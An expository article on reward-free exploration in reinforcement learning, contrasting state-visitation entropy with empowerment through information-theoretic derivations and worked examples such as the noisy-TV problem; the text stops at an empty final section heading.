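# Broad state coverage versus reliable control in reward-free exploration

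## What state coverage and empowerment each measure

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing at some task. The reward might be points in a video game or the distance a simulated robot has walked. In reward-free exploration, the agent acts before anyone has specified a task reward, either to gather data about its environment or to build abilities that a later task may need. It still needs something to maximise, so researchers give it an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience.

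Two quantities are often used in reward-free exploration. State coverage measures how widely and evenly an agent's visits spread over the states of its environment. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choices determine where it ends up. An agent that can go wherever it chooses can score well on both. High coverage is therefore sometimes a sign of control, but visits can also spread for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. A one-line result from information theory shows how much of the spread can come from those other causes.

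### States, policies and bits

A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment. In a simple maze, it is the square the agent stands on. An observation is what the agent sees of the state, which may be only part of it. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and it may involve chance, as in "at every junction, turn left half the time."

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

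$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47, because its outcome is rarely a surprise. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in the middle of a grid that steps up, down, left or right with equal probability: its next cell has 2 bits of entropy. With $N$ possible outcomes, entropy peaks at $\log_2 N$, when all of them are equally likely.

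Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. It is defined as $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, or the uncertainty about it, and $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. If someone sets a working light switch by tossing a fair coin, the switch's position gives 1 bit about the lamp, but it would give none if the switch were disconnected. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, works out an intermediate case, a binary channel that delivers the wrong output a quarter of the time. The output still has 1 bit of entropy, but knowing the input gives only about 0.19 bits about it.

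### Coverage as the entropy of visits

In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked what an agent could learn efficiently without a reward signal. The question matters in practice because methods that improve a policy directly tend to work when random actions sometimes reach a reward, but tend to fail when rewards are sparse. One natural objective that needs no reward is to visit the states as uniformly as possible.

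Making this precise takes a distribution over states for a policy that runs forever. Hazan and colleagues use the discounted one:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, step 0 gets weight 0.1, step 1 gets 0.09, step 2 gets 0.081, and so on, with the weights adding up to one. The paper prints the sum from $t=1$, but its matrix formula for the same distribution requires the sum to start at $t=0$. The objective is to find the policy that maximises the state-visitation entropy $H(d_\pi)$.

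Entropy is appealing partly because it is a concave function of the visitation distribution. It is not concave in the policy, so adjusting the policy directly to increase entropy can stop short of the maximum. Hazan and colleagues use the concavity in an algorithm that keeps a mixture of policies. In each round, the algorithm estimates how often the mixture visits each state and assigns higher rewards to states visited less often. It then uses a planner to find a policy that does well on these temporary rewards and adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight. They prove that the mixture's entropy comes within any chosen margin of the maximum, provided the planner and the estimates are accurate enough.

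Researchers still use this objective. *SUN* (2026) lists this work first in a line of methods that target the visitation distribution, and equates maximum entropy with uniform coverage. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) drop the discount and maximise the entropy of long-run visits to state-action pairs. A discount factor sets a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and they argue that an exploring agent should also count the states beyond it. Their objection seems fair if the aim is to collect data, but the discounted version has the advantage of corresponding exactly to a modern definition of empowerment.

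### Empowerment as a channel from choices to the future

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a utility function that nobody would have to redesign for every creature and task. They thought that sugar around a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person each bring more options. Othello players already used a crude version of this idea called "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

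Counting actions is not enough, however. Two actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. So Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n_t$, and "receives" whatever its own sensor reads $n$ steps later, $S_{t+n}$. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information it could carry under any way of choosing the actions:

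$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n_t)} I(A^n_t; S_{t+n}).$$

Empowerment is zero when the agent's actions make no difference to what it senses. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a deterministic world, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor readings the agent can bring about. In Capdepuy's two extreme cases, an agent on a line that can jump to any of $N$ positions has $\log_2 N$ bits of empowerment, while an agent whose every action produces a random reading has zero, however varied the readings are.

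The original definition of empowerment measures an agent's influence on its own sensors, so influence that the agent never perceives does not count. Many later reinforcement learning papers assume that the agent sees the whole state, so they measure its influence on the state directly.

The "max" in the formula makes empowerment a potential quantity, the most information the agent could send with any controller. Capdepuy stresses this and distinguishes it from the information that actually flows under the controller the agent has. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call these potential and effective empowerment. In their example, a hiker standing on a peak with trails down every side has high potential empowerment, while a hiker who takes one trail or another according to choice has high effective empowerment. They also prove that states with high potential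 empowerment are central, in a specific informational sense.

Ji and colleagues also change the definition in two ways. Their agent does not commit to a fixed list of actions. It picks a skill, which is a policy selected by a label $z$, and a skill can react to what happens along the way. And they read the state at a random moment $\tau$, not after exactly $n$ steps: the clock stops at step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Call the state at that moment $S_+$. From a given starting state,

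- effective empowerment is $I(Z;S_+)$ for one particular set of skills, with the label $Z$ drawn uniformly;
- potential empowerment is the largest value that $I(Z;S_+)$ can take over all sets of skills and all ways of drawing the label.

A class of practical methods trains for something close to effective empowerment. In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) describe the objectives of these methods as variants of empowerment. They informally call an agent "in control" if it can steer events in line with its intentions. The methods differ in what they count as the future, which can be the final state, the state at a random time, or the entire path.

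### How coverage splits into control and a remainder

The random clock uses the same weights as the visitation distribution, so the probability that $S_+$ equals $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is $d_\pi(s)$. Coverage and control can therefore both be described in terms of $S_+$.

Suppose the agent draws a label $z$ with probability $p(z)$ and then follows that skill. Write $d_z$ for the skill's visitation distribution and $d = \sum_z p(z)\,d_z$ for the average over skills. Coverage is the entropy of the average, $H(S_+)$. The information that the label carries about the state is

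$$I(Z;S_+) = \sum_z p(z)\sum_s d_z(s)\log_2\frac{d_z(s)}{d(s)}.$$

Split the logarithm of the fraction in two. The part with $-\log_2 d(s)$ adds up to $H(S_+)$, and the part with $\log_2 d_z(s)$ adds up to $-H(S_+|Z)$. Rearranging,

$$H(S_+) = I(Z;S_+) + H(S_+|Z).$$

State coverage, measured as the entropy $H(S)$, equals control, the mutual information $I(S;Z)$ between states and skills, plus a remainder $H(S|Z)$, the state entropy left once the skill is known. Researchers build skill-learning objectives from this relation, and *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) sorts the methods by which form of the mutual information they optimise. Some use $H(S) - H(S|Z)$ to optimise state entropy explicitly, and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) adopts their approach because of its results on the URLB benchmark. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control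 Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) write empowerment as the same subtraction, with actions in place of skills. They point out that it measures intentional control and excludes diversity that comes from noise or passive diffusion.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so coverage is an upper bound on the control that a set of skills exercises, but high coverage doesn't guarantee any control. This bound applies only to effective empowerment, since an agent that never leaves its starting square has no coverage but may still be able to reach many other squares. The number of skills sets a second upper bound, because $K$ skill labels can carry at most $\log_2 K$ bits.

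The remainder, $H(S_+|Z)$, is the uncertainty about the agent's whereabouts that persists when the skill is known. It mixes contributions from three sources:

- Outside noise. Wind, other agents or a noisy TV (a source of unpredictable observations whose content the agent cannot choose) can change the state whatever the skill does.
- The policy's own random choices. A skill that tosses a coin at each junction scatters the agent even in a world that is perfectly predictable.
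- Movement over time. The clock stops at a random moment, so a skill that passes through many states leaves $S_+$ uncertain even if every step of the route is fixed.

Information theory can separate them. Let $U$ stand for all the random draws the agent makes inside its own policy. With a fixed starting state,

$$H(S_+|Z) = I(S_+;\tau|Z) + I(S_+;U|Z,\tau) + H(S_+|Z,\tau,U).$$

The terms measure, in order, how much the stopping time explains, how much the agent's own randomness explains once the time is known, and how much is noise that neither explains, which can only come from outside the agent. The boundaries between the terms are partly a matter of convention. For example, if the state depends on whether the agent's coin toss matches a coin toss in the environment, the agent's toss alone explains nothing, and the whole bit counts toward the noise term. The total remainder does not depend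 on these conventions.

### Four doors

An agent stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. It receives a label drawn uniformly from one to four and walks through the door with that number. We read the state once the agent is inside. All four rooms are equally likely, so coverage is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The label determines the room, so the remainder is 0 and control is 2 bits.

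Now the agent has the same four labels, but a gust of wind pushes it through a random door instead of letting it choose. Coverage is still 2 bits. Knowing the label doesn't narrow down the room, so the remainder is also 2 bits and control is 0. A record of the rooms the agents visited would look the same in both cases.

Two more agents reach the same coverage by other routes. One has working legs but ignores its label and rolls a four-sided die. The other ignores its label and tours the rooms in a fixed order, one per step, while an observer reads its state at one of those four steps, picked evenly. (Suppose that an agent with working legs can also stay in a room or go straight to any other.)

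| Agent | Coverage | Control (effective) | Source of the remainder | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through the door its label names | 2 bits | 2 bits | no remainder | 2 bits |
| Wind pushes it through a random door | 2 bits | 0 bits | outside noise | 0 bits |
| Rolls its own die | 2 bits | 0 bits | its own random choices | 2 bits |
| Tours the rooms in order | 2 bits | 0 bits | movement over time | 2 bits |

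The die-roller is less artificial than it looks. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues returns a mixture of policies. The agent draws one at the start and keeps it, so the policy's index could serve as a skill label. But Hazan and colleagues also cite a standard lemma that some single policy, whose random choice of action depends only on the current state, has exactly the same visitation distribution as the mixture. Replacing the mixture with that policy removes the label and whatever control it carried but leaves coverage unchanged, so measuring $d$ alone cannot distinguish the two.

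The coverage score can also favour chance over choice. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a world with a starting state and two others, in which the agent moves once and then stays where it lands. One action, TEST, leads for certain to one of the two states, and the destination reveals an unknown fact about the world. The other action, RANDOM, leads to either state with equal probability and reveals nothing. Every policy that maximises state-visitation entropy picks RANDOM. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent's visits under TEST split 0.1 to 0.9 between the start and the destination, which gives 0.47 bits of entropy, all from movement over time. RANDOM adds 0.9 bits from randomness in the environment, for a total of 1.37 bits.

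## How outside noise raises coverage without adding control

A gust that pushes an agent through a random door completely overrides the agent's choice. Most noise is milder. The agent's action still has some effect, but an outside disturbance is added to it. In the simplest model of this, the agent takes a single step along a line.

The agent stands at position $s$ and pushes itself by an amount $A$, to the right if $A$ is positive and to the left if it is negative. A disturbance $N$, which the agent neither chooses nor foresees, shifts it further, so it lands at

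$$S' = s + A + N.$$

Let $A$ and $N$ be independent and Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), each with mean zero. The variance of $A$, written $P$, is the action power, a measure of how hard the agent typically pushes. The variance of $N$ is $\sigma^2$. A sum of independent Gaussians is again Gaussian and the variances add, so the entropy of the landing point is

$$H(S') = \tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e\,(P+\sigma^2)\big).$$

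For someone who knows the action, only $N$ remains uncertain, and its entropy is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$. Control is the difference between the two:

$$I(A;S') = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

More noise increases coverage (the first formula) and reduces control (the second). With the action power fixed at 1, raising the noise variance from 1 to 15 adds $\tfrac12\log_2(16/2) = 1.5$ bits of coverage and cuts control from 0.5 bits to about 0.05.

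| Action power | Noise variance | Coverage | Control | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.55 bits | 0.50 bits | 2.05 bits |
| 1 | 15 | 4.05 bits | 0.05 bits | 4.00 bits |
| 15 | 1 | 4.05 bits | 2.00 bits | 2.05 bits |

In the last row, the agent gets the same extra coverage by pushing harder, which gives it about 43 times as much control as the agent in the row above. The landing points have variance 16 in both rows, so you couldn't tell the two agents apart from a record of their positions, however long.

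The figures in the coverage column depend on the units, because they are entropies of a continuous quantity. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would add $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits to each one. This change of units wouldn't affect control or the differences between coverage figures.

The model also needs the limit on action power. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, note that the mutual information would otherwise have no upper bound: an agent that could push arbitrarily far could space its actions so widely that the noise never blurred two of them together. Under a power limit, a Gaussian action is the best possible choice, so the control column gives potential as well as effective empowerment. (Their formula for the mutual information lacks the factor ½, which would double the control figures.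 The 2023 formula of Tiomkin and colleagues includes it.)

The agent can regain some of the lost control by repeating the same push. Over $n$ steps, the pushes produce a displacement with variance $n^2P$, while the independent disturbances partly cancel, so their total variance is only $n\sigma^2$. Control over the final position is then $\tfrac12\log_2(1+nP/\sigma^2)$, and fifteen steps are enough to restore the half bit that the noise of variance 15 removed. This works because a position on a line keeps the effect of every push. In many other systems the effect fades, as when friction brings a pendulum back to rest. In the linear system that Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby simulated, only the recent part of the control signal influenced the output, so lengthening the signal soon stopped adding capacity.

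### Where the noisy television came from

Discussions of outside noise in this field usually turn to a thought experiment about a television, which grew out of a flaw that Jürgen Schmidhuber found in one of his own designs. He had proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model, which predicts what will happen next, made a mistake. The controller would seek out situations the model predicted badly, the model would learn to predict them, and the reward would fall, sending the controller elsewhere. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) points out that this fails when the environment is partly random, because the controller will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts, where the mistakes never stop. The paper proposes rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. In a test world with 100 states and partly random reactions, an agent with that reward reduced its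 model's error up to ten times faster than random search did.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes one agent that sits "in front of a screen full of white noise" and another that always stays in the dark. Neither has anything to learn, because the noise cannot be compressed and the darkness compresses to almost nothing. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) repeats both examples and adds a world of boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds a generator of white noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress should open the red boxes. For an agent rewarded only for seeing as many different things as possible, the blue boxes would work at least as well.

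Later authors disagree about which of Schmidhuber's works to cite for the television example. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trace the problem to 1991, while Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, cite the 2010 article for the example of an agent stuck watching static. Both choices seem defensible, since the screen was added after the problem was first described. The example included a television by 2015, when *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* discussed robots in front of "a television with white noise".

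In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent control it. Edwards told Quartz that the idea of letting the agent flip through channels came from the thought experiment (*Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*). The remote control makes the problem harder because the agent's own actions now cause the noise. Burda and colleagues observe that an agent that causes the randomness itself can reward itself without making any progress.

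Coverage measured over observations has a similar weakness to rewards for prediction error, because TV static produces new images as reliably as it produces prediction errors.

### Three televisions with 256 pictures

How much control a television offers depends on its buttons. Suppose three televisions can each show 256 different pictures. The agent knows which picture is on the screen, acts once, and looks again one step later.

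The first television draws a new picture at random at every step, whatever the agent does. The next picture has $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits of entropy. Knowing what the agent did doesn't reduce this entropy, so control is 0.

*Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) describes a version in which the agent can switch channels but always gets random images. If every channel shows fresh noise at every step, switching has no effect the agent could predict, and control is still 0.

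The second television has a shuffle button. Pressing it draws a picture at random from all 256, and leaving it alone keeps the current picture. An agent that always presses the button still gets 8 bits of picture coverage, as before. But it can now choose between keeping the current picture and drawing another at random, which gives it nearly one bit of control.

The calculation goes as follows. If the picture has changed, the agent must have pressed the button. If it has not changed, the agent almost certainly left the button alone, but there is a small chance $\varepsilon = 1/256$ that a press drew the old picture again. Which of the 255 other pictures comes up carries no further information about the button. So the channel has two inputs and, in effect, two outputs, and errors occur in only one direction. Information theorists call this a Z-channel. If the agent presses with probability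 $p$, then

$$I = H_2\big(p(1-\varepsilon)\big) - p\,H_2(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_2(x)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives the capacity,

$$C = \log_2\!\Big(1 + (1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}\Big) \approx \log_2 1.975 \approx 0.98 \text{ bits},$$

which the agent reaches by pressing slightly less than half the time.

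A choice between two actions can carry at most 1 bit, so a bigger library of pictures hardly increases control. With a million pictures instead of 256, picture coverage could reach about 20 bits, but control would still be just under 1 bit.

The third television has a number pad with a key for each picture. An agent that presses each key equally often gets 8 bits of coverage, and because the key determines the picture, all 8 bits are control.

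| Television | Highest picture coverage | Most control one action can have |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by itself | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| Shuffle button | 8 bits | 0.98 bits |
| Number pad | 8 bits | 8 bits |

The two figures for the shuffle button come from different behaviour when measured over a single step. An agent that always presses exercises no control, since it never does anything else. An agent that presses about half the time exercises 0.98 bits of control, but its next picture has only 4.95 bits of entropy because the picture often stays the same. Over a long run the difference in coverage disappears, because each shuffle makes all 256 pictures equally likely and even occasional pressing eventually spreads the visits evenly.

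Schmidhuber suggested in 2010 that an agent maximising empowerment might prefer actions that lead to random, high-entropy inputs. The formula for exact empowerment subtracts the random part, leaving only the value of being able to turn the randomness on and off, which is at most 1 bit for a single button.

The 0.98-bit figure applies when the agent commits to its actions in advance. A longer list of presses doesn't help, because the final picture is still either the old one or a random one. The agent gains more control if its skills can react to the screen. For example, it can have one skill for each picture, such as "press until picture 37 appears, then stop." Any given picture takes 256 presses on average to appear. Within 1,000 presses the agent finds the target picture about 98% of the time, which gives it roughly 7.7 bits of control. Given enough time, a random source that the agent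 can stop is therefore nearly as good as a number pad. The agent can't stop the first television, so it has no control over it however long it waits.

### How strongly a television attracts an observation counter

An agent that tries to maximise the entropy of what it sees can spend most of its time watching a television that occupies 1% of a maze. Fickinger and colleagues derived the exact fraction of time as part of the argument for Adversarial Surprise, a training method in which two policies compete over how surprising the agent's observations are.

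In their setting, the agent is in a hidden state $s$ and sees an observation $o$ drawn at random from that state's distribution. They assume that no two states produce the same observation, so an observation always reveals the state. Such environments are called block MDPs. The agent spends a fraction $\mu_i$ of its time in state $i$, and the observations there have entropy $h_i$, called the emission entropy. A room that always looks the same has $h_i = 0$.

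The entropy of the state and the observation together comes out the same in whichever order one learns them:

$$H(S) + H(O|S) = H(O) + H(S|O).$$

Since the observation reveals the state, $H(S|O) = 0$. The term $H(O|S)$ is the average of the emission entropies, weighted by time. Therefore

$$H(O) = H(S) + \sum_i \mu_i h_i.$$

Observation entropy is state entropy plus average emission entropy. An agent can raise it by visiting more states or by spending more time in noisy ones, and the total doesn't show which it did.

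To find the best split, maximise $\sum_i \mu_i h_i - \sum_i \mu_i \ln \mu_i$ while keeping the fractions $\mu_i$ summing to 1. Natural logarithms are more convenient here, so $h_i$ is now in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the derivative with respect to each $\mu_i$ must vanish:

$$h_i - \ln\mu_i - 1 - \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}.$$

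A state that shows $k$ equally likely pictures has $h_i = \ln k$, so $e^{h_i} = k$. The agent therefore spends time in each state in proportion to the number of pictures there, so it sees every picture equally often.

In an environment with 99 quiet places, each with a single view, and one place with a television that shows 256 pictures, there are 355 views in all. An agent that maximises observation entropy divides its time evenly over these views, so it spends $256/355 = 72\%$ of its time at the television. Its observation entropy is $\log_2 355 = 8.47$ bits, but its location entropy is only 2.70 bits. Dividing its time evenly over the 100 places instead would lower its observation entropy to 6.72 bits and raise its location entropy to $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits.

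Even a tiny screen can show far more than 256 pictures. One with twenty black-or-white pixels can show about a million, and by the same formula the agent would spend 99.99% of its time in front of it. Fickinger and colleagues describe the agent in this limit as stuck in front of the noisy TV.

The paper labels the formula as the behaviour of random network distillation (RND), a popular method that rewards a network's prediction errors, but this seems too strong. The formula describes an ideal maximiser of observation entropy, whereas RND's bonus changes as the network learns and, as the paper mentions, shrinks as states become familiar. An agent with Schmidhuber's original reward for its model's mistakes would behave differently from both. Once the model had learned the places without noise, only the television would still produce a reward, and in the long run the agent would have no reason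 to leave it.

The derivation also assumes that every visitation distribution is attainable. The maximum runs over all ways of dividing up the agent's time, including ones that no policy could achieve. How much this matters depends on the world:

- In a maze where the agent moves reliably, can walk every passage in both directions and can stand still, some policy achieves any division that gives each place a positive share of the long-run time. The 72% is then exact.
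- If the agent must move to a different place at every step, it can't be at the television more than half the time.
- With discounted visits, distance matters too. If the television is ten steps from the start and $\gamma = 0.9$, at most $0.9^{10} = 35\%$ of the weight can fall on it.

Such constraints change the percentage of time the agent spends watching television but don't remove the incentive to watch. The score still includes emission entropy, so among the ways the agent can divide its time, those with more television still get extra credit.

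### Counting true states instead

In the example of the 100 places, counting true states instead of observations prevents outside noise from raising coverage, provided that only the agent's location counts as the state. The emission term then drops out of the score, and the best policy spends 1% of its time in each place, including the television room.

But the reply holds only if the state leaves out the television's picture, and a state is supposed to describe the agent's situation fully. Suppose the television switches on when the agent enters the television's room, and the state includes the picture. There are then 99 quiet states and 256 television states, so a policy that visits all 355 evenly spends 72% of its time in front of the television, exactly as the observation counter did.

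If the television runs all the time, whether or not the agent is there, each state consists of a place and a picture, which makes $100 \times 256 = 25{,}600$ states. The picture adds 8 bits to the state entropy wherever the agent is, so the agent gains nothing by going to the television, and the best policy still divides its time evenly among the places. The television therefore raises the coverage score by 8 bits, to 14.64 bits, without changing the agent's behaviour. Noise can distract the agent only if it depends on where the agent goes or what it does.

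Leaving the picture out of the state is sometimes justified. In the setting of Fickinger and colleagues, the environment draws each observation afresh and the old one doesn't affect what happens next, so a description without it still predicts everything that follows. They measured coverage in their test worlds by the number of rooms visited, because a single room could produce many different observations.

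This doesn't work for the shuffle button. Its picture stays on the screen until the next press, so predicting the next picture requires knowing the current one. The picture is therefore part of the state, and an agent that counts true states gets the full 8 bits for a device that offers less than 1 bit of control per press. A designer could count only locations, but that requires knowing beforehand which parts of the state matter. It would also ignore the 8 bits of real control that the number pad offers.

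### Fog, wind and ice

Noise can also act on the agent itself. Fog makes it hard to see where the agent is, while wind or slippery ground changes where it ends up. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby's equations distinguish sensor noise, which affects the sensor's reading of the state, from process noise, which affects the movement. They then combine both into a single term for everything the agent doesn't control, because their version of empowerment, like the original, measures the agent's influence on the sensor reading.

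Suppose that, on the line from the start of this section, the agent pushes with power 1, the wind has variance 1, and fog adds random error with variance 14 to the agent's position sensor. The readings then have a total variance of 16, which gives them 4.05 bits of entropy, and the agent has 0.05 bits of control over them, the same as with heavy noise. The fog doesn't affect the agent's true position, which still has 2.55 bits of coverage and 0.5 bits of control, so counting true states solves the problem in this case.

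If the extra variance of 14 comes from stronger wind instead, the true position has 4.05 bits of coverage and 0.05 bits of control, and a perfect sensor would not change either figure. A designer also can't leave this noise out of the state, as they could with the television's picture, because the wind moves the position that coverage is supposed to measure.

Such noise can reduce control even when it doesn't raise coverage, as an icy grid shows. The agent can step in any of four directions, but on ice it slips half the time and moves in a random one of the four. It therefore goes the way it intended with probability 0.625 and in each of the other directions with probability 0.125. If the agent always heads north, the entropy of its next cell is 0 bits on dry ground and 1.55 bits on ice, so by this measure the ice makes it look like a better explorer. If it chooses its directions evenly,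 the entropy is 2 bits on either surface, but its control falls from 2 bits on dry ground to 0.45 bits on ice.

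## How a random policy visits every state without steering to any

Even when every action has its intended effect, an agent that acts at random can visit all states equally often without choosing where it ends up.

Take a ring of eight cells. At each step the agent moves one cell left, stays where it is, or moves one cell right. Every four steps, someone rolls a fair eight-sided die and calls out the number of a cell. Four agents live on separate copies of the ring:

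- The random mover ignores the number and picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3.
- The drifter picks its actions in the same way, but the wind overrides them and blows it left, nowhere or right with equal probability.
- The circler ignores the number and always steps right.
- The courier takes the shortest way to the cell with that number and waits there for the next call.

In the long run, all four visit the eight cells equally often, so each has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of coverage. The position records of the random mover and the drifter also have identical statistics.

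Potential empowerment over four steps depends only on what the agent's actions could do. Four steps are enough to reach any of the ring's eight cells, so any agent whose legs work has 3 bits of potential empowerment, whether or not it uses them, and the drifter has none. Effective empowerment, measured here as the information the called number carries about the agent's cell four steps later, is 3 bits for the courier and zero for the others.

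| Agent | Coverage | Potential empowerment, four steps | Effective empowerment over commands | Information in the recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 2.72 bits |
| Drifter | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Circler | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Courier | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The last column shows how much information a record of the agent's four actions gives about its final cell, given its starting cell. The random mover scores close to the courier, even though it isn't steering toward any cell.

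### The 2.72 bits that nobody sends

The random mover is equally likely to take each of the $3^4 = 81$ possible sequences of four actions. Of these, 19 bring it back to its starting cell, 16 take it one cell to the right and 16 one to the left. Another 10 on each side take it two cells away, and 4 on each side take it three. The remaining 2 (four lefts or four rights) both end at the opposite cell. The entropy of this distribution is 2.72 bits. The four actions determine the final cell, so the mutual information between the actions and the final position is also 2.72 bits.

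After sixteen steps, the random mover is almost equally likely to be anywhere on the ring, and its recorded actions carry 2.999 bits about its position. Over a single step they carry $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, the most any agent on this ring could achieve. By this measure, the random mover has perfect one-step control, even though it chooses its actions without any aim.

This is not a fault in the definition of potential empowerment, which describes the connection between actions and future states. The random mover's actions happen to be a good test signal for that connection, just as an engineer can measure a telephone line's capacity by sending random signals, whether or not anyone has something to say over it.

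An agent that picks its actions evenly does not always reach capacity. Over four steps, the random mover falls 0.28 bits short because many action sequences lead back to the start and few lead to the far side. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme example, an agent with 100 actions of which 99 have the same effect. If the agent picks evenly, its actions carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the outcome. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent has two distinct options and could use each half the time. The paper gives this as a reason to measure capacity instead of assuming that the agent picks its actions evenly.

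### Raw actions and skill labels

The puzzle goes away once we separate the action from whatever decided it. Let $Z$ be the called number, $A$ the four actions and $S$ the final cell. The number can affect the final cell only through the actions, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(A;S) = I(Z;S) + I(A;S|Z).$$

The left side is the information that the actions give about the final cell. On the right, $I(Z;S)$ is the part due to the command, and $I(A;S|Z)$ is the part due to the agent's random choices. For the courier, the equation is $3 = 3 + 0$. For the random mover, it is $2.72 = 0 + 2.72$.

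Whether a random policy has control over its outcomes depends on what one takes the input to be. If the input is the raw action, the policy has control, because acting differently would have changed the outcome. If the input is a skill label, the policy has control only if something that selects the agent's behaviour also selects the outcome.

Records of actions and positions can't show whether the moves were chosen to reach particular cells. Suppose the random mover reads its moves from a list instead of rolling dice, and whoever wrote the list wanted it to end up in particular cells. If the lists look random to an outsider, the records will look the same as they did with dice, but all 2.72 bits will now be control exercised by the writer. An experimenter would have to vary the lists and see whether the agent's destination changes with them.

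A label can also select the actions without affecting the state. If the drifter obeyed the commands "push left" and "push right", an observer could identify the command perfectly from its pushes but learn nothing about it from its position. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), a method for learning skills without a task reward, therefore requires skills to be distinguishable by their states rather than their actions.

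The same method also trains each skill to act as randomly as possible. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that full randomness is incompatible with distinct skills. A policy that picks all actions with equal probability must ignore its label, so nobody can infer the label from the states. Ji and colleagues work through a small case with three skills and three exits. If every skill picks an exit at random, the label carries zero bits of information about the exit, but if each skill has its own exit, the label identifies that exit.

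An agent can, however, act partly at random and still be partly controllable. Suppose the command specifies only one half of the ring, and the agent goes there and then wanders at random among its four cells. In the long run its coverage is still 3 bits, with 1 bit coming from the command and 2 from the wandering. *Diversity is All You Need* relies on this, because random skills can stay distinguishable if they keep to parts of the state space that are far apart.

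### When actions follow the state

The raw action is an even worse measure when the agent can see where it is. Suppose the drifter always pushes in the direction the wind has just blown it. Its pushes have no effect, but the wind determines three of its four recorded actions. Those actions therefore reveal three of the four gusts, and the record carries 1.14 bits of information about the drifter's final cell.

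The original definition of empowerment avoids this because the agent commits to its whole action sequence in advance. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set it beside Capdepuy's later version for agents that react to what they observe. That version replaces mutual information with directed information,

$$I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};O_i\,|\,O_{1:i-1}),$$

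where $O_i$ is the observation that follows action $A_i$. Each term counts only what the actions add to what earlier observations already revealed about the next one. The drifter's pushes merely repeat earlier observations, so its directed information is zero. Abel and colleagues also recall a conservation law: the total mutual information between actions and observations is the flow from actions to observations plus the flow in the other direction. For this drifter the total over four steps is 4.75 bits, all of it flowing from observations to actions.

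Directed information doesn't rule out the random mover, though. Each of its actions determines the next cell and adds 1.58 bits, for a total of 6.34 bits over four steps. The total can exceed 3 bits because it covers the whole path. The random mover's actions cause its movements, so no test of causation will exclude it, and only a label can show that no one is choosing where it goes.

### Invalid tool calls as random moves

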